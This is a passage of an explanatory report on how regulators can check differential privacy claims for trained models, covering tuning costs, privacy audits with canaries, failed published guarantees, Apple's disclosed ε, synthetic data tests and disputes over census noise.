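Even if every trial run is private, selecting the best one can produce a larger ε than any single run has. Suppose a run scores poorly with probability p, and Mary's claim raises that probability to e^ε · p. The best of ten runs is poor only if all ten are poor, so her claim raises the probability of a poor final result from p¹⁰ to e^(10ε) · p¹⁰. Ten runs at ε = 2 can therefore have a combined ε of 20. Papernot and Steinke confirm that no general rule can guarantee a lower combined ε for a fixed number of runs.

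Their remedy is to draw the number of runs at random. A poor final result then most likely means that the search was short, so the effect of Mary's claim doesn't build up in the same way. Liu and Talwar had already proved that if each run satisfies ε with δ = 0 and the number of runs follows a geometric distribution, the whole search satisfies 3ε. Papernot and Steinke lowered this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution. Neither figure depends on the average number of runs. For DP-SGD, where δ isn't zero, the privacy loss grows slowly with that average.

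The theorem requires the program to pick each trial's settings at random from a list fixed in advance, without learning from earlier trials. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) says that developers commonly use tuning software that does learn from earlier trials, and describes private tuning as still "in its infancy". With the geometric and logarithmic distributions, the most likely number of runs is one, so the search may well end before it finds good settings. A developer who then starts again loses the guarantee. The released weights won't show that the search was restarted, so the verifier depends on the developer's account of it.

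Developers can reduce the privacy loss from tuning by having fewer settings to tune. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) proposes a method meant to set the step size automatically, so that one run is enough. Developers can also tune on public data, which adds no privacy loss, although the results may not carry over to the private data. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) repeated experiments on 11 techniques for private training. They reproduced all the original results, but only seven techniques fully delivered their claimed improvements on other datasets or models.

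Reports rarely include the privacy loss from tuning, as far as specialists can tell. Papernot and Steinke wrote in 2021 that people often ignored it entirely. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) calls it "often totally ignored", and according to *DC-SGD* (2025), most existing work leaves it out. These are impressions rather than counts, but they agree, so a verifier should assume that a reported ε excludes tuning unless the report states otherwise. Papernot and Steinke suggest publishing two figures, one for the final run and one for the whole search. If the insurer's ε of 2 covers only the final run, the full figure could be 4 to 6 even if the insurer had followed Papernot and Steinke's method.

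### Noise on a real computer

The mathematics of DP-SGD assumes that the noise is continuous. But computers store numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of digits, so the noise and the result can take only certain values.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the true total is 0 without Mary's claim and 0.5 with it, and that the program can add only whole-number noise. If the published result is 137.5, her claim must have been in the data. Adding more noise wouldn't help, because whole-number noise can never turn 0 into 137.5. An outcome that is possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour breaks the e^ε limit for every ε, so its probability has to be counted in δ.

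The gaps between actual floating-point numbers are far smaller and less regular, and training mixes and rounds the noisy sums many times before anyone sees the weights. How much an observer could learn in practice depends on the particular program. The reported ε doesn't include this leakage, because the accounting program uses only the intended noise multiplier. A developer can fix this by rounding the sums to a fixed grid, adding noise designed for that grid, such as the *discrete Gaussian*, and using an analysis that matches. The random-number generator also matters, because an observer who could predict its output could subtract the noise. A verifier needs the code to check either point.

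### A floor under the noise

Better accounting has steadily lowered the ε that developers can report for a given amount of noise, which raises the question of how far this can go. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit that no accountant can get around. For one shuffled pass over the data in M steps, at least one of two things must be true:

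σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

Here σ is the noise multiplier, and κ measures how much better than guessing the best observer can do. If a is the error rate when false alarms and misses are equally common, then κ = (1 − 2a)/√2. Guessing gives a = 50% and κ = 0.

With 10,000 steps, either the noise multiplier is at least 0.23 or κ is at least 0.32. In the second case, an observer can hold both the false alarm rate and the miss rate to about 27%, and ε can't be below about 0.98 when δ is tiny. Longer training barely lowers the noise threshold, which is still about 0.16 at a billion steps. Ertan and van Dijk show that a similar limit, up to a constant factor, applies to Poisson subsampling. In their experiments, noise at these levels substantially reduced accuracy.

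They conclude that DP-SGD can't combine strong privacy with high accuracy under the standard worst-case assumptions. But the theorem shows only that a noise multiplier below the floor forces ε to be about 1 or more, which many developers would be happy to report. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of about 0.61 is well above the shuffling floor of roughly 0.22 for a pass over a dataset of its size, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt Google's ε of 2. A noise multiplier above the floor doesn't ensure good privacy, though, since Chua and colleagues' shuffled run had a noise multiplier of 0.5 and an ε of 11. A verifier can use the formula to quickly spot inconsistent reports, such as an ε of 0.5 for a shuffled run with a noise multiplier of 0.1.

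Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption that an observer sees every noisy update, not to the algorithm itself. Assuming a weaker observer might allow better numbers, but the guarantee would then cover fewer situations.

### What a checkable report contains

NIST published the final guidelines by Near and colleagues, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025. NIST (2025) says they are meant to help people evaluate promises "made (and not made)" when an organisation uses differential privacy, including in machine learning. Its news release gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines arrange the factors behind such a promise in a pyramid and describe *privacy hazards*, the common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

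Dibia and colleagues, a team that also includes Near, asked their 12 experts what a standard privacy label should contain, along the lines of the nutrition label on food. The answers fall into nine groups:

- the privacy parameters, such as ε and δ
- the unit of privacy
- the accuracy of the results
- the mechanism
- the hyperparameters
- who holds and processes the data
- the results of practical attacks
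- an explanation of what the guarantee means
- other details, such as the software and any public data used

One expert complained that people overlook everything besides ε, and seven said the unit of privacy is often overlooked. Opinions on a reasonable ε ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five experts considered values up to 4 common or ideal, and one said that above 10 there is "basically no privacy".

The experts generally liked the idea of a two-layer label, with a simple layer for the public and a technical one behind it. They would put hyperparameters in the technical layer, if anywhere. One thought publishing the clipping limits might be redundant once the label gives the overall guarantee. That may be true for a reader who trusts the developer, but a verifier can't recompute ε without the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps. None of the nine headings covers how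 the developer formed batches, which can change ε more than fivefold, or how they defined neighbouring datasets, which can double it.

For the insurer, a checkable report would state that the unit of privacy is a policyholder, that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one policyholder, and that the code uses Poisson subsampling with a given probability. It would list the number of steps, the clipping limit, the noise multiplier, δ, and the name and version of the accounting program. It would also describe how the software generates noise, which training stages the guarantee covers, and how many trial runs came before the final one. It would give separate ε values for the final run and the whole search.

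Publishing all this can leak information if the insurer chose its settings without privacy protection, as Papernot and Steinke's outliers show. Their method avoids the problem because its guarantee covers the chosen settings as well as the model. The regulator can use the full list to rerun the accounting and confirm that ε follows from the stated settings. To check whether the insurer's code actually drew its batches and added its noise as stated, the regulator has to examine the code and obtain evidence that it produced the model.

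## Can outside tests show that a privacy guarantee holds?

The regulator could also test the insurer's claim of ε = 2 by experiment. In a *privacy audit*, an auditor plants records in the training data, usually odd ones called *canaries*, then uses membership inference to guess from the trained model which ones were used. Membership inference can also serve as evidence in disputes over whose data a developer used, but an auditor already knows which records were used and wants to measure how well the training hides this.

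Differential privacy limits how good these guesses can be, so guesses that are too good disprove the claim. Suppose the auditor trains many models with a canary and many without it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models with the canary that the auditor correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models without it that the auditor wrongly flags. Taking logarithms in the earlier formula for alarms about Mary's claim gives

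ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

If the auditor flags 20% of the models trained with the canary and 1% of those trained without it, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. If ε were 2 and the auditor still flagged 1% of the models trained without the canary, it could flag at most about 7.4% of those trained with it.

A few lucky guesses could also produce these rates, so the auditor has to allow for chance. The usual method, the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, replaces the TPR with the lowest value that fits the results at a chosen confidence level, and the FPR with the highest. At 95% confidence, the same 20% and 1% give these bounds:

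| Models trained | ε is at least |
|---|---|
| 100 with the canary, 100 without | 0.8 |
| 1,000 with, 1,000 without | 2.3 |
| 10,000 with, 10,000 without | 2.8 |

The audit with 100 models of each kind would not refute the insurer's claim, but the larger ones would.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this approach on DP-SGD, with canaries designed to influence the model even after clipping. Their lower bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proved ε. They pointed out that the number of runs limits how high a lower bound an audit can establish. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, an auditor who guesses right every time can show only that ε is at least 4.54. Such an audit could not disprove a claim of ε = 8 even if the training gave no privacy.

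### A published guarantee that failed

In 2022 researchers published Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD, with its code. They reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the code in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). Their canary was a mislabeled image of a digit with a checkerboard pattern added in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it, and flagged each model whose error on the image fell below a fixed threshold.

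They correctly flagged 4,922 models and wrongly flagged 174. After allowing for chance, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%, so

ε ≥ ln( (0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274 ) ≈ 2.8

The auditors' figure is more than ten times the claimed value, and the probability that chance misled them is below one in ten billion. They note that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

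The privacy guarantee assumed that the noise matched the largest effect one record could have. The code underestimated this effect by a factor of 4,096, the batch size, so the noise was too small by the same factor. The developers confirmed the error and began correcting the noise, although the right amount makes the model much less accurate. Experts can easily make this kind of mistake. Two of the developers, Near and Darais, later co-wrote the NIST guidelines on evaluating privacy guarantees, and Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar errors.

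### From many runs to one

Training 200,000 small digit classifiers is feasible, but nobody can do the same with a language model that costs millions of dollars to train once. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of runs to two by observing every training step. DP-SGD adds noise from a known bell curve at each step, so an auditor can treat the steps as separate observations and estimate the curve from common outcomes rather than rare ones. In one comparison, this method came close to the proved ε after 1,000 observations, while a method that ignored the shape of the noise needed 100 million. The method works only if the auditor can see the noisy updates and the noise has the assumed shape.

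Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to audit a single run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses the coin flips and can skip the doubtful ones. If δ is negligible, the expected share of correct guesses is at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

If ε is 2, an auditor guessing which canaries were in the training data should be right at most 88% of the time on average, or about 440 times in 500. The auditor would get 460 or more right less than 1% of the time, so an auditor who did could reject the insurer's claim. The guesses aren't independent, because all the canaries affect the same model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit holds anyway. Their first test, on an image classifier with a proved ε of 4, showed that ε was at least 1.8.

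An auditor of a language model can plant text instead of images. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes some canaries with moderately unpredictable endings and others made of two rare tokens that never appear side by side in the rest of the data.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the tightest one-run audits so far. Earlier one-run audits turned each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. The new audit keeps the scores and fits one bell curve to those of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones. The further apart the curves are, the higher ε must be. Agrawal and colleagues audited an image classifier trained with 5,000 canaries and a proved ε of 8, then repeated the audit after introducing common programming errors that raised the true ε. The table compares their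 lower bounds with those from Steinke's method and a 2025 method by Mahloujifar and colleagues.

| Code | True ε | Steinke | Mahloujifar | Agrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

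An audit catches an error only if its bound exceeds the claimed value of 8. Agrawal's method caught all three errors, Mahloujifar's two and Steinke's none. The extra power of Agrawal's method depends on assuming that the scores follow bell curves and that ordinary records don't disturb them, which the other two methods don't need to assume. These assumptions held closely in the team's checks, but a verifier would need to recheck them for a different training method.

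### Audits that overstate

An auditor must choose the score above which a record is judged to have been in the training data. Many auditors tried a range of thresholds on their results and reported whichever gave the highest ε. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated such audits on a system whose true privacy level they knew. Lower bounds on ε stated with 95% confidence should exceed the true value at most 5% of the time, but these did so up to 19.4% of the time, so a regulator who relied on them could wrongly accuse nearly one in five honest developers.

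Dorseuil and colleagues then repeated the main published audits and recalculated the bounds with valid methods, such as choosing the threshold on one part of the results and measuring on the rest. One of these audits, from *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024), uses only the final model but starts training from weights chosen to make leakage as visible as possible.

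| Audit | Proved ε | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Nasr | 8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Steinke | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Steinke | 8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Across all the affected audits, the valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative, giving false alarms in fewer than 1% of the simulations. All three teams in the table had acknowledged the problem in their papers. The refutation of Backpropagation Clipping is still valid because Tramèr's team chose the canary and the threshold in preliminary runs and then discarded those models. Agrawal's method also avoids the problem because it uses no threshold.

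### Why a passed audit doesn't confirm the guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee covers every possible dataset, record and attack, while an audit tests only a few of each. One successful attack can therefore refute the guarantee, but a failed attack may only mean that the auditor chose a weak canary. Tramèr and colleagues note that their own test would not have confirmed the algorithm's privacy even if the checkerboard digit had revealed nothing.

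A low measured ε is weak evidence of privacy even when the auditor uses the best known tests. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual records during training. With the filter, a broad set of published audits gave an ε close to zero, although the ε they could prove stayed the same. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered training is more private than anyone can prove, or the audits miss some privacy leakage. They call the measured ε a moving target because a new attack can only raise it.

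Auditors may also know too little about the population the training data came from. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, studied a simple case where the model is a noisy average of n records. To do as well as an attacker who knows the population fully, an auditor may need roughly n + n²ρ² further records from it, where ρ measures the added noise. With 10,000 training records and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million records, up to a constant factor. Existing attacks use roughly n records and couldn't make use of more, so audits based on them may understate the leakage.

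Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that verifying a guarantee takes at least as many runs as breaking one. To verify a strong guarantee, an auditor needs enough runs to detect even a very slow leak. If the auditor can only submit datasets and see the results, no number of runs can verify a guarantee with δ = 0, because a revealing outcome might be too rare ever to appear. When δ is positive, the auditor needs about 1/δ² training runs on each dataset, which is about 10²⁰ for the insurer's δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

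A verifier who has the source code doesn't need repeated runs, but no general procedure can efficiently compute ε from a program. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2019) shows that even for programs without loops, deciding whether a given ε holds is coNP^#P-complete, and computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve such problems. Approximating ε is also hard. Loops make the decision harder still, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023), which also cites a proof that no algorithm can always give the right answer for a broader class of programs. These results concern arbitrary programs, whereas DP-SGD has a known ε because its designers chose steps they could analyse.

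All these obstacles apply even when the developer is honest. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues consider a dishonest company that trains models on any datasets an auditor sends and lets the auditor study every resulting model. They proved that for any differentially private training algorithm, there is another that violates the guarantee arbitrarily badly, yet no auditor with realistic computing power can tell the two apart by such queries. The proof assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can feasibly forge without the secret key. Secure websites and software updates depend on the same assumption.

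The theorem means that a service can get a perfect result in a black-box audit, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, and still provide no privacy at all. The audit assumes that the service handles other people's data in the same way as the auditor's, and better canaries can't test that assumption. The theorem doesn't suggest that any real company treats the two differently. To be assured of privacy, the verifier needs evidence about the training computation itself, so Bell and colleagues design a private algorithm that makes such evidence easier to check.

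### Catching honest mistakes

Audits are still useful for finding programming errors, because these aren't designed to evade detection. Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to cryptanalysis, in which researchers attack ciphers to find out which ones to trust. A guarantee that has withstood many serious attacks deserves more confidence than an untested one, as long as the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditors.

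Access to the code helps most with finding mistakes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. The tool then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset while forcing those steps to give the same outputs. Code that should depend only on the noisy outputs must behave identically in both runs, so any difference reveals a leak and its location. The tool also checks whether the data entering each noisy step changed by more than the program's declared limit, the type of error that undermined Backpropagation Clipping. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source privacy libraries, including the widely used Opacus, and found 13 violations. Their tests need far less computing than training thousands of models, but a clean result covers only the datasets and parts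 of the code that the tester tried.

Access to the training run also strengthens an audit. An auditor who sees every noisy update can look for the canary's effect at each step, instead of searching for it in the finished model after thousands of later updates have blurred it. Gilbert and McMillan found that even an untrusted description of the algorithm can substantially reduce the number of runs needed. They conclude that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the developer must give up some secrecy. With the right pair of datasets and enough repetitions, the estimate from a many-run audit approaches the true ε, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports that estimates from one-run audits of some algorithms seem to stay below it.

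A practical audit of the insurer would start before the final training run. The regulator would supply the canaries, randomly choose which ones to include, and later receive the noisy updates and the code. A measured ε clearly above 2 would give the regulator strong grounds to reject the privacy claim. If the measured ε were below 2, the regulator could rule out many common mistakes, provided that the insurer had treated the canaries like any other insurance claims and handed over the updates from the run that produced the model.

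## What did the disputes over published privacy guarantees turn on?

The developers of Backpropagation Clipping confirmed the error an audit had exposed, and both sides agreed on what ε = 0.21 meant. Other disputes over privacy guarantees have been harder to settle. Apple and its critics argued first about an ε that Apple had not disclosed, then about the unit it should cover. The inventors of InstaHide and many sellers of synthetic data promised privacy without defining it. Researchers published several algorithms with incorrect privacy proofs. The US Census Bureau disclosed its method and settings, but opponents objected that the noise made the statistics less accurate. Most of these cases concern statistics rather than trained models, but a verifier of the insurer's claim could face any of these problems.

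### Apple: a hidden ε and a disputed unit

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some user data with *local* differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its data before sending it. Apple didn't reveal its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the value in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by reading the settings files, tracing the program as it ran and changing settings to see what happened.

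They found an ε of 1 or 2 for each record that a device sent. But a device could send several records a day, and their privacy losses add up. The settings in macOS 10.12.3 allowed these amounts for the four features Apple had announced:

| Feature | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
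| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links feature didn't yet work on Macs, so the limit there was effectively 6 a day. On iPhones, which sent one new word a day instead of two, the limit was 14. The allowance grew every day and unused amounts carried over, so a user's total privacy loss had no ceiling. Wired reported that Google's own analysis of its comparable system for Chrome gave an ε of 2 per item and at most 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime.

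Apple told Wired that its users had opted in and that the researchers were wrong to add up the losses. It said it did not link different types of data, build profiles of users over time or keep IP addresses. Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the company behaves as badly as possible. Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone, and someone might link the data in a way Apple had not thought of.

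Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired the example of a phone that reports every day, at ε = 14, whether its owner has a one-in-a-million illness. One report can raise an analyst's odds by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the analyst could be about 50% sure after one day and almost certain after two. The example exaggerates the risk to health data, because 14 was the total for all four features. The Mac settings allowed an ε of only 2 a week for health data, so the same increase in odds would take seven weeks.

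Apple later published its figures in *Differential Privacy*, a technical overview covering iOS 11. It gives an ε of 2 per record for health data and 4 per record for the other features it lists, with a limit of one or two records a day. The health records contain only the types of data that users edit, such as sleep or weight, not the data themselves. If each feature has its own limit, the figures add up to an ε of 38 a day, more than twice the total that Tang and colleagues had criticised.

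Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* also states the unit of privacy, a single event such as typing one emoji. Apple's small numbers and the critics' large ones can therefore both be correct, since Apple was describing the protection of an event and the critics were asking about the protection of a person. To protect a person over months of use, Apple relies on its servers to discard the links between records. Outsiders can't verify that the servers do this, although local differential privacy is meant to spare users from having to trust the server. Tang and colleagues left open how much removing those links would help.

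Apple's two documents also give different formulas for the noise. The device turns an emoji into a row of bits with a single 1, then flips each bit with a small probability. For a stated ε of 4, the overview gives this probability as 1/(1 + e^ε), or 1.8%, while *Learning with Privacy at Scale* gives it as 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), or 12%. Replacing one emoji with another changes two bits, so the actual ε is 4 with the 12% probability and 8 with the 1.8% probability. Tang and colleagues had found the 12% probability for new words and counted it as an ε of 2. If the older software encoded words the same way, the true figure was 4.

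Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that Apple's system takes liberties that undermine its claim to collect data "using differential privacy". Apple disclosed its settings for iOS 11, but such disclosure is still voluntary. In a later post about Apple Intelligence, Apple promises "a mathematical guarantee" that it won't discover rare prompts, but doesn't state an ε.

### InstaHide: nothing to test against

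Huang, Song, Li and Arora presented InstaHide in 2020 as a way for developers to train on private images without exposing them. It blends each private image with several others and randomly flips the signs of the resulting pixel values. Developers then train a model on the scrambled images in the ordinary way. InstaHide took second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize, but its inventors had not formally defined the privacy it was supposed to provide.

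InstaHide assumed that images could be scrambled enough to hide the originals and still be useful for ordinary training. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proposed two privacy definitions of their own in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*. They proved that instance-encoding schemes cannot meet the stronger definition, then broke InstaHide in practice under the weaker one.

Without a definition of privacy, a successful attack doesn't settle the argument, because the defenders can say it targets a set-up they never recommended, or change the settings. If a developer claims differential privacy with a stated ε, others can test the claim by checking whether an attack exceeds the limit. A developer who wants to train on scrambled data therefore needs to state a definition and prove that the scrambling meets it, for example by adding enough noise for differential privacy.

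### Synthetic data: similarity tests as proof of privacy

Suppose the insurer wants to sell data to researchers. It could train a model on its real claims and sell *synthetic* claims that the model generates to resemble them. To show that such data are private, many companies measure how similar the synthetic records are to the real ones and approve the dataset if the two aren't too similar.

A similarity test can easily miss a serious leak. Suppose the test measures the average distance between each synthetic claim and the nearest real one. If one of 10,000 synthetic claims is an exact copy of Mary's, the average falls by only about 0.01%, and the dataset passes.

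Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, constructed examples where the tests passed despite severe privacy violations. They also recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data, using only queries to one trained generator and the results of the privacy tests. Outliers are the people with the most unusual records, and a privacy breach often harms them most.

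Training the generator with differential privacy did not stop this attack, because the generator's ε doesn't cover the test results. The tests compare synthetic records with the real data, so their results also reveal something about the real data. To restore the guarantee, the insurer would have to either add noise to the test results and count them towards ε, or keep them secret.

Similarity tests can also raise false alarms. In an example from *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), a synthetic record reproduces a real one whose identifying details fit 250 people in the population. The copy doesn't reveal which of the 250 it came from. A company that treats every close match as a breach will overestimate the risk and needlessly make its data less useful. A close copy is dangerous when the original record is easy to trace to one person, so a regulator needs to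 know how rare the copied records are as well as how closely the synthetic ones match them.

### Sparse vector: proofs with mistakes in them

Even a precise definition doesn't help if the proof is wrong. The *sparse vector technique* answers a series of yes-or-no questions about whether some count is above a threshold, adding noise to both the threshold and the counts. It is attractive because only the yes answers use up the privacy budget.

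Researchers published many variants of the sparse vector technique, some of which promised more than the original. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) found a subtle error in the proof for a variant that supposedly used no extra privacy budget for either yes or no answers, and showed that this variant doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Others had already used it to select features for machine learning and to generate synthetic data. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) found that most variants were not private. According to *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017), at least six variants had supposedly been proved private, and four of those proofs were wrong.

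*Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes one of the faulty variants, which adds noise to the threshold but not to the counts. Suppose the insurer uses it to check whether the number of car claims exceeds a noisy threshold, then does the same for home claims. There are 11 car claims and 10 home claims if Mary's claim is for her car, and the reverse if it is for her home.

If Mary claimed for her car, the method answers yes for cars and no for homes whenever the noisy threshold lies between 10 and 11. If she claimed for her home, those answers would require a threshold both below 10 and above 11, which is impossible. The answers therefore prove that she claimed for her car, so the method cannot satisfy the privacy guarantee for any finite ε.

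*LightDP* (2016) traces another mistake to influential 2011 lecture notes by Aaron Roth, who later co-wrote the standard textbook on differential privacy with Dwork. The algorithm in the notes published a noisy count after each yes answer but reused the noise from the threshold test. Anyone who saw the count could therefore tell that the noisy threshold was no higher than that count, which leaked some of the information that had to stay secret to protect all the earlier no answers. Drawing fresh noise for the published count fixes the problem.

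Once someone had found these errors, there was little to dispute, because a counterexample like Mary's is conclusive. Lyu and colleagues published an improved version of the sparse vector technique. They also pointed out that the technique is unnecessary when all the questions are known in advance, because an older method then gives more accurate answers.

### Getting a computer to check the proof

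Several expert readers had missed these mistakes, so researchers began to build software that checks privacy proofs. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* describes one approach, called a *coupling*, which compares a run that includes Mary's claim with a run that doesn't. It pairs the random noise in the two runs so that both give the same answers, then adds up how much less likely the noise is in one run than in the other.

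For the sparse vector technique, suppose her claim can raise any count by at most 1. If the run with her claim also has a threshold that is 1 higher, every count that was below the threshold in the other run is still below it. This one shift in the threshold noise uses ε/2 of the privacy budget and covers all the no answers, no matter how many there are. The yes answers need further shifts, which use the other ε/2. In the faulty variant from Mary's example, the counts have no noise to shift, so the proof fails.

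LightDP automates much of this reasoning. Not finding a proof doesn't establish that an algorithm leaks, but it can show where the argument fails. Testing tools search for actual violations. The tool in *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) rejected the four faulty sparse vector variants and accepted the two sound ones.

A correct algorithm can still fail if the computer generates the wrong noise. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a library written in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. SampCert includes correctness proofs for the rules for adding up privacy losses and for the programs that generate discrete Gaussian and Laplace noise. This noise takes only whole-number values, so it avoids the rounding problem that affects floating-point noise. The verified code for Gaussian noise was faster than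 an existing unverified program.

If the insurer used SampCert, the regulator would no longer have to trust anyone's hand-written proof for these parts. It would still have to trust Lean and the computer's source of random bits, and it would need evidence that the insurer ran this code.

### The 2020 census: privacy against accuracy

The Census Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential, but politicians, planners and researchers want detailed local figures. For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy and explained the method in public. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program adds noise to important counts, then builds an artificial record for every person and housing unit that fits the noisy counts. As a matter of policy, the Bureau leaves some figures, called *invariants*,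 exact and excludes them from the privacy accounting. They include the state populations that determine each state's seats in Congress.

In June 2021 the Bureau set ε at 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. An ε of 17.14 alone would let an observer's odds rise by a factor of about 28 million. The Bureau divided this budget among many tables and levels of geography, so a single table reveals much less, but the overall guarantee is weak by most specialists' standards. Many data users still thought the Bureau had added too much noise.

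A reader's comment on a 2026 blog post about the census illustrates their complaint. The 2020 figures for Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish community in New York, include 17 Native Americans. The reader doubted they existed but couldn't tell whether the number came from added noise, data-entry errors or real residents.

The Bureau argued that older methods were no longer safe because faster computers, voter lists and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people. Johnson and Bowen recount in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau had simulated attacks that reconstructed individual records from published tables and matched them to names. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper countered that random guessing would also produce many correct matches. The two sides therefore disagreed about both the size of the danger and the drawbacks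 of preventing it.

Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy. Its first exhibit in the *Notice of Evidentiary Submission* (2021) was a paper on the difficulties of deploying the method, co-written by John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist. A three-judge court refused to block the method in June 2021, and Alabama later dropped the case. States across the country used the noisy data to draw their voting districts, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

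Republican groups in Florida brought a second challenge in 2025, although the state population totals had no added noise. The court dismissed their complaint in February 2026 because they had sued too late. Their new complaint focused on *imputation*, the Bureau's method of filling in missing people. The judges dismissed that complaint too, in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026), because it was late and because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that gave them the right to sue. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. None of these rulings decided whether the noise was excessive.

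The government instead settled the matter by order in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) changed the rules for all new Census Bureau statistics. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau may now make data coarser, for example by grouping ages into ranges, or withhold them as a last resort. It may no longer add noise, swap records between places or publish synthetic data. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

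The Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued jointly with four other organisations, predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by Abowd and five others, shows how exact totals can give people away even after coarsening. Here is her example with invented numbers. A county has a brewery and a bottling company in each of two towns, North Bend and South Bend. The published totals never describe a single company:

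- The county's two breweries employ 42 people.
- South Bend's two beer businesses employ 35 people.
- The county's two publicly owned beer businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 17 people.

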